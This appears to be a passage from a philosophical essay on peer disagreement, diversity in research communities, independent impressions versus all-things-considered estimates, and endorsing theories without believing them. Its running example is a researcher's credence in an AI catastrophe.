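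Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. On the usual account, doctors had two hypotheses about the cause, acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. He had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. As in the simulation, one misleading result reached everybody, and researchers gave up on the bacterial hypothesis for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

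The history doesn't seem to have gone that way. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They had done so because other scientists had failed to replicate early claims about particular bacteria, surgeons could treat ulcers quite well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and physicians were putting more of the blame on stress and heredity. Palmer also cited a paper in which two researchers had warned about the stain, so his readers could have known that his result was doubtful. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't illustrate harm from too much communication, and suspect that other examples will be hard to find. The case is still a good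 example of Kitcher's problem, because hardly anyone was working on the hypothesis that turned out to be right.

The simulated effect is also fragile, and limiting communication helps most when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. If the new drug works 51% of the time rather than 50.1%, limiting communication among ten doctors improves the group's success rate by less than 2%. From 52.5% upwards it makes no difference. Large groups hardly benefit even at 50.1%. When 100 doctors all share their results, they find the better drug in 99.12% of runs and take 20 rounds on average, compared with 100% of runs and 1,977 rounds when each hears from only two neighbours.

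In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity matters little in easy problems and warns that preserving it can delay consensus and polarise a community. But he also cites laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving group decisions work by temporarily keeping a variety of solutions under consideration.

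Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is a hard problem, but it is not much like the doctors' problem. The doctors get thousands of new results in every round, whereas the camps get no direct results about the event they disagree on. Long discussion has barely moved either camp, so premature agreement is hardly the main danger. If anything, the camps resemble the doctors who are too stubborn to agree within 10,000 rounds.

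### The small skeletons of Flores

In a 2013 paper that Fleisher summarises, Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt studied a dispute over the remains of very small hominins (members of the human family) from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists assign them to a new species, *Homo floresiensis*. Others think they were modern humans with a hereditary condition that made them unusually small.

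De Cruz and De Smedt credit the disagreement with three benefits. It produced new evidence, because each side looked for something that would convince the other. It led researchers to re-examine old evidence and notice assumptions that nobody had properly supported. And it helped overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, because opponents raised objections that people rarely raise against their own views.

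One case can show that disagreement sometimes has these effects, but not how often. There was no comparison group of palaeoanthropologists who agreed about the bones from the start, so it is hard to know how much of the new evidence would have turned up anyway. The case may also make disagreement look more useful than it is, because a dispute that produced nothing would have made a poor example. Fleisher also cites psychological experiments in which groups that began by disagreeing and then debated the question reached better answers. These are stronger evidence about cause and effect, though an experimental task is very different from a scientific controversy that lasts for years.

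Both sides could also measure the bones, whereas people who disagree about AI have no catastrophe to examine. The Flores case doesn't show that anyone needed to be overconfident, either. A palaeoanthropologist who saw a 40% chance that the bones belonged to a new species could still have looked for evidence for that view and answered objections to it.

### Effort and credence

In the ten-researcher example, the three people working on B give it 20%, like everybody else. Their credences don't need to match their work. If all ten had talked themselves into giving B 50%, they would have split five and five, and their real chance of success would have been 83.2% instead of 86.6%.

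Zollman's stubborn doctors help the group by holding unreasonably strong opinions, but they need those opinions only because every doctor in the model prescribes the drug she thinks is better. The only way to keep a doctor prescribing the new drug is to keep her convinced of it. In a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues also examine, scientists usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes deliberately try the other. Limited communication still helps when they do this 5% of the time, but at 35% the group does better if everyone shares everything. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend having stubborn or exploratory researchers, who keep both theories under investigation, over restricting communication. Exploratory researchers can do this without overrating the theory that looks worse.

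Exploring is a burden on the person who does it, while the whole group benefits, so Zollman expects people to explore too little if left to themselves. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) judge many ways of keeping a field diverse to be impractical or unethical. They see promise in coordination by funding bodies, which can pay three people to work on B without asking them to believe it.

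Scientists may also need to tell one another how likely they think each theory is. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists who each had a credence in the phlogiston theory and in the oxygen theory and, separately, expectations about what would happen if each theory were true. Eight scientists observed only how much gas a burning substance takes up, about which the two theories initially made the same prediction. The other eight observed only the change in the substance's mass, which favours oxygen. When the scientists shared only their expectations under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared their credences, both groups came to favour oxygen. This supports developing a theory in detail while reporting an honest credence in it. However,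 the simulated scientists didn't choose what to observe, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep doing enough work on a theory they had stopped favouring.

Lougheed's *Disagreement and Change of View* grants for the sake of argument that conciliationists are otherwise right, but defends the bolder conclusion that future benefits to inquiry can justify a researcher in keeping a belief that a peer disputes. The most serious objection, as Lougheed recognises, is that the belief may be useful without being rational, and this is hard to answer. Christensen gives the example of a philosopher who works better because he thinks he is God's gift to philosophy. In any case, the benefits of disagreement seem to come mainly from the work and the arguing, which the three people on B can do with a credence of 20%. If some people could work hard only on a theory they believed, they would still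 be overconfident, even though the field might benefit.

The case for working on a doubted theory also weakens as more people work on it. In the example, a fourth person on B would lower the field's chance of success from 0.866 to 0.858. So the researcher can't use the division of labour to justify working on a doubted theory without knowing how AI research agendas are already divided between the camps' views.

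Anyone who takes advice from the field also has to distinguish how much effort a theory receives from how likely researchers think it is. A minister who asks the ten researchers about theory B should hear 20% from each of them, including the three who spend their careers on it. If she relied instead on the share of researchers working on B, she would put its probability at 30%.

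## Forum writers keep two estimates of one question, late 2000s to 2021

After the researcher averages her 20% with a sceptic's 0.12%, she can honestly give two answers when asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. Her independent impression, the estimate she would give if she put no weight on the mere fact that others disagree, is still 20%. Her all-things-considered estimate is 10.06%. The names for these two numbers, and the custom of keeping both, come from blogs and internet forums.

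### A missing word

In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a person had to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Hal Finney discussed the results in *Conformity Questions*, an April 2008 post on the group blog Overcoming Bias. Each subject heard the group get the answer wrong 12 times. A quarter of the subjects never went along with it, only 5% went along every time, and 32% of the subjects' answers were wrong. This independence dismayed Finney, though most people would probably find it reassuring. He argued that when eight people tell you your eyes are deceiving you, they are usually right.

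A reader named Rolf Nelson commented that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before taking the others' opinions into account. *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who want to do as much good as they can), traces the concept back to this comment. Finney took it up the same day in *Naming Beliefs*, using the example of people who guess how many beans are in a jar. Their guesses are more accurate on average if they write them down than if they call them out in turn, because later guessers partly copy earlier ones. So even people who want to follow the consensus need to know what each person would have thought without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested the term "independent impression", and the economist Robin Hanson proposed "independent belief" and "first impression".

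Asch's subjects already had two answers: their own impression, which they kept private, and the group's answer, which they gave in public. About two-thirds of the conformity disappeared when they could write their answers down instead of saying them aloud. Many of those who had conformed said afterwards that they had still believed their own eyes. Under the custom that grew out of Finney's post, people instead tell the group their own impression and let the group's opinion change what they believe.

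A 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley shows why a group needs to hear those impressions. Smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did. When three real subjects sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Each person saw that the others were calm and assumed nothing was wrong. Finney thought it would help if people could say what they had noticed before looking at anyone else.

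Hanson applied a similar idea to research. Patri Friedman had defended people who enjoy holding beliefs that most others reject, on the grounds that they develop unpopular hypotheses and collect evidence for them. In *What Belief Conformity?* Hanson agreed that people should explore a variety of hypotheses, but replied that they can do this without holding a variety of beliefs. This is very close to the separation policy, but he doesn't explain what would keep someone working on a hypothesis she doubts as much as everyone else does.

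### Where an impression stops

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk revived the distinction in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that grew out of Overcoming Bias. They wanted habits that would slow the spread of false ideas even when nobody knew which ideas were false, as hand-washing slows the spread of germs. Following Nelson's suggestion, they proposed that people separate their impressions, which rest only on evidence they have verified themselves, from their beliefs, which also draw on other people's impressions. They preferred this to a rule of passing on only what you have checked yourself, because that rule would leave people with very little to say.

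Hanson liked this proposal but doubted that anyone could separate impressions from beliefs, because evidence can be indirect to many degrees. Suppose one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago. Neither has verified it, and it is unclear whether either has an impression or only a belief. The problem is worse for AI risk, because nearly everything a researcher knows about the most advanced systems comes from other people's reports. If she had to set those reports aside, she would hardly have an impression.

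Michael Aird's definition, from a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids much of this difficulty. He allows an independent impression to take account of the reasons other people give for a view, but not the fact that they hold it or how trustworthy they seem on the topic. The researcher may therefore use a company's test results, a colleague's argument and the encyclopedia, but not the fact that a group of capable people ended up at 0.12%.

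Her estimate still includes some deference, because a large question contains smaller ones. If she takes the date at which AI will surpass people from a survey of experts, her 20% already includes their opinions about timing. Working out a separate impression for each smaller question would soon leave her with more numbers than she could track, so it seems more practical for her to say which parts of her estimate she took on trust.

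### Why each number needs a label

People who adjust their estimates towards one another without saying so can mislead their listeners. Suppose three people privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 40%, 10% and 10%. They speak in that order, and each later speaker reports the average of their own estimate and the earlier reports. The first says 40%. The second averages 40% and 10% and says 25%. The third averages 40%, 25% and 10% and says 25% too. A newcomer who averages the three reports gets 30%, although the private estimates average 20%.

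Nobody has lied or made an arithmetical mistake. But the first speaker's opinion is in all three reports, so it makes up two-thirds of the newcomer's average. The second speaker's opinion makes up two-ninths of it and the third's only one-ninth. The result depends on who happens to speak first:

| Private views, in order of speaking | Reports | Newcomer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10%, 10% | 40%, 25%, 25% | 30% |
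| 10%, 40%, 10% | 10%, 25%, 15% | 16.7% |
| 10%, 10%, 40% | 10%, 10%, 20% | 13.3% |

The reports also make the group look more united than it is. In the first row, the private views are 30 percentage points apart, but the reports differ by only 15. A newcomer who knew the order and the averaging rule could work out the private views from the reports, but without labels she can't tell that the reports are averages.

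The first speaker can be misled too. In *EA Concepts* (2018), Aaron Gertler imagines two equally good forecasters who think the chance of rain is 60% and 80%. The first says 60%. The second averages the two figures and reports 70%, and the first then averages 60% and 70% to get 65%. Because the 70% already included his own view, he has moved only half as far as he should have. Similarly, if the researcher says 20% and a sceptic replies with an adjusted 10.06%, she will average again and stop at about 15%. Both will believe they have met in the middle, though their estimates are still about five points apart.

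The word "independent" can also mislead, because two people may form their impressions without relying on each other's conclusions but still use the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each arrives at 70%. If they have seen entirely separate evidence, they should multiply their odds of 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If they have read the same papers, they have no reason to go above 70%. The researcher and the sceptics have studied the same material, so averaging suits their case better than multiplying.

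According to a commenter on LessWrong's *Public beliefs vs private beliefs*, the terms "independent impression" and "all-things-considered belief" are now fairly well established and are meant to prevent double-counting. Commenters on *EA Concepts* endorsed keeping the two separate but agreed that people rarely do so in conversation, so the practice may be less common than the terms.

### Publish one number and believe the other

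In an October 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis, who then worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued at length for keeping both estimates. He held a demanding form of conciliationism, in effect the equal weight view.

In one of Lewis's examples, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have thoroughly discussed whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, only that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. If they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring either one. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis concludes that they should both move to 60%.

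Adam might object that he has information Oliver lacks, such as the shape of the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account. If Adam started from Oliver's 60% and then raised it because of the leaves, he would count his own evidence twice, repeating the newcomer's mistake within his own reasoning.

Lewis also appeals to the accuracy of crowds. If people make their mistakes independently, the average of ten guesses typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred about a tenth. Members of one camp who learned from one another probably don't make their mistakes independently.

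Lewis noticed an irony in his advice, which was that the independent impression is usually the more useful number to publish, because other people can combine it with their own, while the all-things-considered estimate is mostly for private use. One reader objected that someone who publishes one number and acts on another will look insincere, or will seem not to act on what she says she believes. If a medical researcher announced a strong link between dental floss and cancer but kept flossing because other experts disagreed, people would be right to ask what she really thought. The reader suggested publishing both numbers, which seems better than Lewis's rule. Publishing both matters even more for a government adviser, because a minister may act on a single answer without averaging it with other estimates.

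Lewis also thought the distinction could protect research, which would stall if everyone deferred to the consensus. He thought a researcher could believe the experts are mistaken and act on that belief in her work, while accepting that her line of research is probably a dead end. He worried that most people couldn't maintain both attitudes, and that groundbreaking researchers might have to be overconfident. If so, he wrote, the community should limit the damage and not treat overconfidence as a virtue.

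Aird, by contrast, reports his independent impressions freely but bases his decisions, explicitly including those about his research and career, on his all-things-considered beliefs. His own impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia might be more likely than extinction and deserves more attention than it gets. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he chooses what to work on. By this rule, the researcher should use her 10.06% estimate to choose topics and her 20% estimate in conversations and papers.

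The practical difference may be small, since Kitcher's and Strevens's models showed that a 10% credence can be enough to justify working on a neglected theory. But Aird's rule shows that someone who keeps two estimates must still decide which one should guide research.

### One long argument or several short ones

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already drawn a related distinction between two styles of reasoning in 2014. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he describes sequence thinking as building a single model of the world from one's best guesses and accepting whatever it implies. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, seeing what each recommends, and giving more weight to those that are less likely to be badly wrong.

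His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for doubts. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice. She cuts the space charity's figure by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, because the calculation is speculative, the organisation may be less competent, experts prefer the other charity and charities like it have a worse record. This leaves a quarter of the first figure and one eight-thousandth of the second. The space charity still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as large as the vaccine charity's, and an estimate that includes all the people who might one day live in space can easily be that large.

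A cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits how much any fragile argument can count. Karnofsky calls a view robust if it would probably hold up after more information and thought. If a fragile argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, he gives the argument no more weight than if it implied that animal welfare was 10 times as promising. He also wants more robust support for stranger conclusions.

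Unlike a compromise estimate, this cap prevents a possible loss from outweighing almost everything else a government does, however large it is. If the researcher multiplies the loss of everyone on earth by 10.06% instead of 20%, the result is about half as large but can still do so. The cap also doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability. Karnofsky points out that a cluster thinker may reach a decision without settling any of the questions a sequence thinker would have to answer first.

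Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Hanson broke the case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) into ten claims, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. Ten claims at 80% have a joint probability of about 11%. If the probability of one claim is actually one in 100,000, the joint probability drops to about one in 750,000. The researcher's story about AI also depends on a chain of claims. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems usually combine several models, and that a result far out of line with all the others is more likely to be an error than a discovery. He also imagines a drunk person with an ingenious reason to jump from a height. She can't rely on adjusting for her drunkenness while drunk, so a fixed limit on strange arguments would serve her better.

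Karnofsky nonetheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, and needs it more than cluster thinking. Other people can criticise an explicit chain of reasoning, and it can reach conclusions that convention and expert opinion would have ruled out. He says he first dismissed some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found their supporters had researched them much more thoroughly than he had assumed. So he recommends sequence thinking for finding and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options.

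He makes an exception for some new ideas that are probably wrong as they stand. Acting on one can be worthwhile if doing so helps people test and improve it and doesn't get in the way of more promising ideas. When he and his colleagues started GiveWell, they were "provisionally accepting" their theories about influencing donors, though he expected many of them to be mistaken. This sounds much like Bratman's acceptance. It also gives the researcher a better condition than "if I am doing research", because it explains what is special about research. An experiment based on the catastrophe picture may reveal that the picture is wrong, while a law based on it may cost a great deal without revealing anything.

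Commenters on GiveWell's post raised serious problems with the cap. Robert Wiblin imagined that the space charity already had full marks for potential impact, and that astronomers then discovered the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. The charity's score would stay the same. He suspected that cluster thinkers would make fewer mistakes, but make them where the most was at stake. Nick Beckstead thought that one uncertain reason, such as a conceivable nuclear meltdown, should be able to outweigh several firm ones about rudeness and company policy. People in the concerned camp could make the same complaint about AI. Karnofsky replied that sequence thinking also leads to plainly irrational choices, and that his way of combining it with cluster thinking should deal with much of the problem if some people keep exploring neglected high-stakes ideas and strengthening the case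 for them.

The cap therefore favours whichever camp's view seems more normal, and in 2014 that was not the camp warning that AI might kill everyone. The sceptics' 0.12% may also rest on fragile reasoning, but people are less suspicious of a fragile argument for carrying on as usual. Whoever decides which perspectives are robust has a lot of influence over the result, and the two camps would probably decide differently.

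### Yudkowsky against modesty

Yudkowsky attacked what he called modest epistemology in a 2017 book. He thought people should spend most of their time on the question itself, and much less on asking how far to trust themselves or others. Advocates of modesty often cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which implies that two ideally rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but pointed out that such people end up agreeing without ever trying to move towards each other, because each follows the evidence, including the evidence of what the other thinks.

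Yudkowsky's main objection was that modest people throw away information about themselves. As he understood modesty, someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them may count herself only as "a person who thinks her methods are good". That group includes cranks, so she should expect to be as unreliable as its average member. He applied the same rule to dreams. People are asleep for about a third of the time, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If you may consider only that you think you are awake, you should give a 33% probability to being asleep now. Someone who is awake has better evidence than that, even though a dreamer could say the same words.

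He also asked why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. One of them answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky thought this showed that modest people trust their own judgement about when to defer, and that others may then do the same about physics or AI.

Yudkowsky defers to particular people who have earned it, and he did not recommend ignoring everyone. He and Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. He wanted to write a careful script for local groups, and she wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Yudkowsky concluded that when Salamon still disagreed after understanding his reasons, she could be right even if he judged himself the clearer thinker. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her.

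Lewis never proposed averaging everyone's opinion equally, so some of this criticism does not apply to him. He gave theism a probability of 10%. He discounted its popularity because most believers did not form their belief independently, and he discounted the many theists among philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. He would not go much lower than 10% because some very able and well-informed people are religious. Yudkowsky could answer that each of these adjustments relies on Lewis's own judgement. Lewis accepted that people must judge whom to defer to before they can defer, but he compared this to using scientific instruments. People need their eyes to read a thermometer, but they still do better to trust it than to guess the temperature.

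Lewis was less comfortable about applying modesty to itself. Few philosophers accept a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He resolved this by being modest about everything except modesty, which he admitted was inelegant.

Both men thought track records mattered. Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him. Lewis replied that Yudkowsky's approach requires experts to be badly wrong often and outsiders to be able to tell when. He thought the best contrarians were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than right. He credited the community around Yudkowsky with one big success, on AI, and little else. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, is also critical. Its author had read years of old papers and mailing-list discussions and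 came away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's record.

Yudkowsky took AI seriously long before most experts did. That one success matters, but someone can be right that a subject is important and wrong about the probability of disaster. A single success also can't show whether a person is good at choosing when to disagree.

For the researcher, the dispute depends mostly on whether the sceptics really are her peers. If they are, Yudkowsky's experience with Salamon is a reason to move her estimate towards theirs, since they have understood her arguments and still disagree. Yudkowsky would probably be much slower than Lewis to accept the sceptics as her peers. Someone who recognises few peers may keep two estimates that are nearly always the same.

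### Which number is a P(doom)?

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In a later LessWrong thread, *When people ask for your P(doom)*, someone asked whether people answer with their "inside view" or their "betting odds".

The term "betting odds" caused confusion. One commenter took it literally and objected that nobody can enjoy winning a bet on doom. Another illustrated the problem with an example about car accidents. Suppose you think you have a 20% chance of dying in one and don't care who inherits your money. You would still refuse to pay $10 for a contract that pays $100 if you die that way. Anyone who inferred your beliefs from your bets would therefore conclude that you thought the risk was close to zero. The person who started the thread replied that the term was only meant to refer to someone's actual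 belief after considering other people's opinions.

That person defined the "inside view" as what one's models predict before allowing for other people's opinions or for the possibility of being completely wrong. An independent impression leaves out only other people's opinions. The researcher might therefore have three numbers, any of which she could call her P(doom): 30% from her model, 20% after allowing for her doubts about the model, and 10.06% after also allowing for the sceptics' disagreement.

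One participant usually gave none of their actual estimates, and often offered a "signaling answer" chosen partly to persuade people and partly to start an interesting conversation. The same person estimated a 15% chance of dying at the same time as most other humans, and an 80% chance that humanity would be wiped out within a few hundred years. A single P(doom) from this person would be hard to interpret without knowing which event it referred to. Yudkowsky has come to object to the practice of giving P(doom) figures. In remarks collected in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign.

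Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that he gives his independent impression, and that his all-things-considered belief is pretty similar. He did not explain why. He may give other people's opinions little weight, or their estimates may average out close to his own. For example, someone with an independent impression of 10% who averaged it equally with the researcher's 20% and a sceptic's 0.12% would end up at 10.04%.

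## Theories of research commitment without belief, 2013 to 2025

If conciliationism is correct, many researchers should not believe their own theories. Capable people disagree at the edge of any field, and a researcher who gives proper weight to their opinions will often have a low credence in her own theory. Fleisher gives two further reasons for doubt in *Endorsement and Assertion*: many successful past theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, turned out to be false, and the evidence in a new field rarely settles which theory is right. Researchers nevertheless defend their theories for years, and it would be odd to call them all irrational.

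The problem gets worse for the AI risk researcher with each sceptic she meets. After averaging with one, she still gave each of the five claims in her picture about 63%. If ten sceptics lower her credence in the whole picture to about 1.9%, her credence in each claim falls to about 45%, so she thinks each is more likely false than true. Strong dualists hold that she can still believe the claims. If they are wrong, she needs some other attitude to work from, and since 2013 several philosophers have tried to describe one.

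### Speculation, inclination and hypothesis

Sanford Goldberg suggested in 2013 that philosophers speculate about their views, and champion them in debate, without believing them. Fleisher points out in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* that Goldberg lets people champion a view only if they think it is more likely right than wrong. The researcher could therefore champion each of her five claims after meeting one sceptic, but none after meeting ten. She could never have championed the whole picture, because she started out giving it only a 20% chance of being right.

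Zach Barnett uses the word "inclination" for the judgement a person reaches when she sets other people's opinions aside. This is very close to the forum writers' independent impression, but *Six Roles for Inclination* explains more carefully what setting opinions aside involves. Ash plays on a five-person logic team. She works out that a sentence is a tautology, which she remembers as meaning a logical truth. Her star teammate, Violet, says it isn't one, and Ash decides that she has probably misremembered the word. When Ash sets Violet's opinion aside, she must also drop this doubt about the word, because Violet's opinion was the only reason for it. So her inclination is still that the sentence is a tautology. It would have changed if Violet's answer had made her check her working and she had found a mistake, because she could then see the mistake without relying on Violet's opinion.

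A group may do better when its members act on their own inclinations. Suppose the logic team decides by majority vote, Violet is right 90% of the time, each of the others is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When Ash and Violet disagree, Ash should think her own answer has only a 25% chance of being right. But the team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for her own answer, compared with 90% if everyone copies Violet.

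Barnett thinks philosophers should treat their inclinations as their views. In Newcomb's Problem, someone decides whether to take one box or two after a predictor has guessed the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Barnett leans towards taking one box. Many of the philosophers he most respects would take two, and he would probably bet on them if he had to bet on who is right, but he still counts himself a one-boxer. The AI risk researcher isn't in quite the same position, because she leans towards the separate claims but against the catastrophe picture, which she gives 20% even when she sets the sceptics aside.

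Palmira argues in *Rational Hypothesis* that a leaning can also direct research. In his sense, someone who holds a hypothesis keeps leaning towards one answer and uses it as a premise for further inquiry, while treating the question as open. He says nobody can adopt a hypothesis at will, and contrasts it with Cohen's acceptance, which is possible even for someone who leans the other way. He thinks acceptance is too weak to bring the benefits of real disagreement, and cites experiments in which groups whose members really disagreed did better than groups in which some people only played devil's advocate.

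Those experiments are a problem for the idea that a field can get the benefits of disagreement from researchers who honestly give their theory a 20% chance of being right, because such researchers may be more like devil's advocates than believers. But a researcher has chosen her theory and committed part of her career to it, while a devil's advocate in an experiment argues a position only for the length of a task and has no stake in it. The experiments don't show whether she would act more like a devil's advocate or a believer.

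### The moth researcher

A researcher can endorse a theory, in Fleisher's sense, without even leaning towards believing it. His main example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Nobody has done the behavioural studies that would test this hypothesis, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely to be right. But hardly anyone is working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. Over the years she gathers evidence for it, answers objections and sometimes asserts that it is true, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

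A person who endorses a theory in this sense meets seven conditions, the first five of which concern her conduct within a particular research field:

1. She is ready to assert the theory, or to express commitment to it in some other way.
2. She thinks she has an obligation to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research programme partly around it.
5. She stays committed to it in the face of a good deal of contrary evidence.
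6. She regards it as a live option, which means that she doesn't know it to be false.
7. By endorsing it, she aims to promote healthy inquiry.

In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher later softened the list into a description of what endorsers typically do, and allowed that a person may both believe and endorse the same claim. The sixth condition separates endorsement from several kinds of acceptance. An engineer who uses Newtonian mechanics to build a bridge accepts it for that purpose but doesn't endorse it, because she knows it is false.

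Researchers on AI risk fit the first six conditions well, but perhaps not the seventh. Ellie wants her field to find out why moths are colourful, but someone who studies ways of controlling AI may care much more about preventing a disaster than about the health of her field, and would happily give up the research if the danger went away. Her reasons would then be practical, and Bratman's notion of acceptance might describe her better. Many researchers presumably have both motives.

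Ellie can endorse the theory in one part of her life and not in another because endorsement is, in Fleisher's term, a fragmented attitude. Her endorsement governs only what she does in her field, and she could even endorse a conflicting claim in a different field. Fleisher thinks people outside a field, including policy-makers, should usually defer to its experts, while researchers within it should not all defer to the best among them, since that would stifle new ideas. He also holds that people should go by their beliefs and credences when betting, engineering or advising on public policy, so his theory amounts to the separation policy plus an account of the state of mind it requires.

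It also gives a better reason for drawing the line around research. Fleisher argues that researchers may follow the rules of a theory they endorse as long as the consequences stay mostly within the field. By this test, the researcher may use the catastrophe picture to choose an experiment, but endorsement alone does not permit her to use it to write a safety standard that companies will have to follow, even if she writes the standard in a laboratory and publishes it in a journal. Fleisher admits that "mostly" is vague, and a lot of work on AI risk is probably borderline.

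Deferring to experts is also difficult when they are split into two camps. A minister who defers to what researchers assert may mistakenly adopt their endorsements. She needs their credences, which they may never have published.

### Sandwiches and scanners

Ellie's reasons for endorsing the signalling theory aren't evidence for it. A theory isn't more likely to be true because few people are working on it, and the lack of interest may be a sign that it is false. Fleisher calls such reasons extrinsic epistemic reasons. They are reasons to think that endorsing a theory will help people discover truths, whereas intrinsic reasons bear on whether the theory itself is true. His other examples include how easy a theory is to test, whether the researcher has the brain scanner she would need, whom she knows in neighbouring fields, and how much the work excites her.

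Reasons of this kind can't justify a belief, as the example of the philosopher who thinks he is God's gift to philosophy has already shown. In another well-known example, an atheist scientist could get a large grant from a religious organisation, and discover many truths with the money, but only by sincerely believing in God.

One objection is that almost anything could count as an extrinsic reason. Suppose that endorsing theory A would mean working in a laboratory near a good sandwich shop. People think worse when they are hungry, so the sandwiches would help the researcher discover truths, but they hardly seem an epistemic reason for endorsing theory A. Fleisher answers by comparing research to chess. A player might move his rook across the board so that his opponent sees a frightening tattoo on his arm and plays timidly. This would help him win, but it isn't a chess reason for the move,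 because chess has its own standards about how to win. Research fields also have standards, which allow a scientist to choose a topic because others have neglected it, but not because the laboratory is near good food.

This seems right about sandwiches, though the line isn't always so clear. Fleisher says it might be rational for the atheist scientist to endorse theism, because that would improve inquiry in general. But endorsing a theory to please a funder looks rather like endorsing it for the sandwiches. A funder who supported only researchers who worked from the catastrophe picture would give them the same kind of reason. Whether that reason counts would depend on the standards of the field, and people come to AI risk from computer science, economics, philosophy and elsewhere, so they may not share any standards.

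A referee suggested to Fleisher that these reasons are really practical, and he grants that his argument would mostly still hold if they were. What the reasons are called matters little to the researcher, who needs to know whether they are good. Someone who thinks a single honest credence is enough for all purposes could give the same reasons for choosing the same project.

### The expected value of endorsing a theory

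Fleisher turns all this into a rule. A researcher should endorse the theory with the highest expected value, where the value includes both kinds of epistemic reason. For two rival theories, p and q, of which exactly one is true, the rule comes to:

value of endorsing p = (credence in p × value if p is true) + (credence in q × value if p is false)

Endorsing a theory must be worth at least as much if the theory is true as if it is false. More informative theories must be worth at least as much as less informative ones, and contradictions must be worth least. Endorsing a theory is also worth more when the researcher would add more to the theory's chances of success, which is Strevens's idea of marginal contribution. The rule is meant as a standard for judging researchers' choices, and scientists aren't expected to do the calculation.

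He gives no numbers, but it is easy to invent some. Let p be the catastrophe picture and q the sceptical one. Suppose that few people work on p, so that endorsing it is worth 10 if it is true and 4 if it is false. Even a false theory can provoke useful tests. Many people already work on q, so endorsing it is worth only 6 if it is true and 1 if it is false. At a credence of 20% in p:

endorsing p = (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 4) = 5.2

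endorsing q = (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 1) = 5.0

The researcher should endorse p, although she thinks q is four times as likely. With these values, p wins whenever her credence in it is above two-elevenths, or about 18%, and her credence is only slightly higher than that. Averaging it with a single sceptic's lowers it to 10.06%, and p then scores 4.60 against 5.50 for q.

Fleisher has a further constraint, Inertia, for cases like this. Once someone endorses a theory, the value of endorsing it goes up sharply, so that she will stay with it even if it becomes much less probable. Suppose the increase is 2 points:

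| Credence in p | Endorsing p for the first time | Continuing to endorse p | Endorsing q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.20 | 7.20 | 5.00 |
| 10.06% | 4.60 | 6.60 | 5.50 |
| 5% | 4.30 | 6.30 | 5.75 |
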